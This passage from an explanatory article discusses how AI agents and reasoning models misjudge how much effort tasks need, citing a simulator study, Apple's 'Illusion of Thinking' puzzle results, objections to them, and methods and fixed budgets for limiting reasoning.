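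The simulator compared policies that the researchers had written, so it does not show how much effort real agents waste. In a smaller test, GPT-4o edited a real software library and also read more than it needed to, but the excess was milder than in the simulator. GPT-4o was an old model by July 2026, so the result may not hold for newer agents.

Yin and Feng define the right amount of effort as the lowest cost that achieves a set reliability, which differs from maximising expected utility. Suppose success is worth 100, a quick edit costs 1 and works 90 per cent of the time, and a careful one costs 12 and works 99 per cent. The quick edit has the higher expected utility, 89 against 87, but a reliability target of 95 per cent selects the careful one. A reliability target is easier to state when nobody has put a number on how bad failure would be.

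Reasoning models also misjudge how much effort puzzles need. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee and co-authors at Apple tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves discs between pegs. On easy versions, the models often found the answer early and then explored wrong ones. They reasoned for longer as the puzzles became harder, but began to reason less as they neared the difficulty at which they stopped succeeding, even though they had not reached their output limit.

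The wasted work on easy puzzles is a clearer failure than the reduced effort on hard ones. Reasoning less about a hopeless problem can be sensible, since further effort uses computation and has little chance of success. Alex Lawsen objected that some of the hard puzzles required answers longer than the models could output, and that others had no solution. To tell good judgment from giving up too soon, a researcher would need to know how much more reasoning would have improved the chance of success.

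Developers are trying to make this allocation automatic. Yin and Feng cite Ares, a 2026 method that chooses a level of effort for each step and used up to 52.7 per cent fewer reasoning tokens with similar success. But Foster lists runaway use of resources among the recurring failures of deployed agents. A fixed budget set by the user or developer prevents the worst cases without requiring the agent to calculate the value of thinking for another minute.
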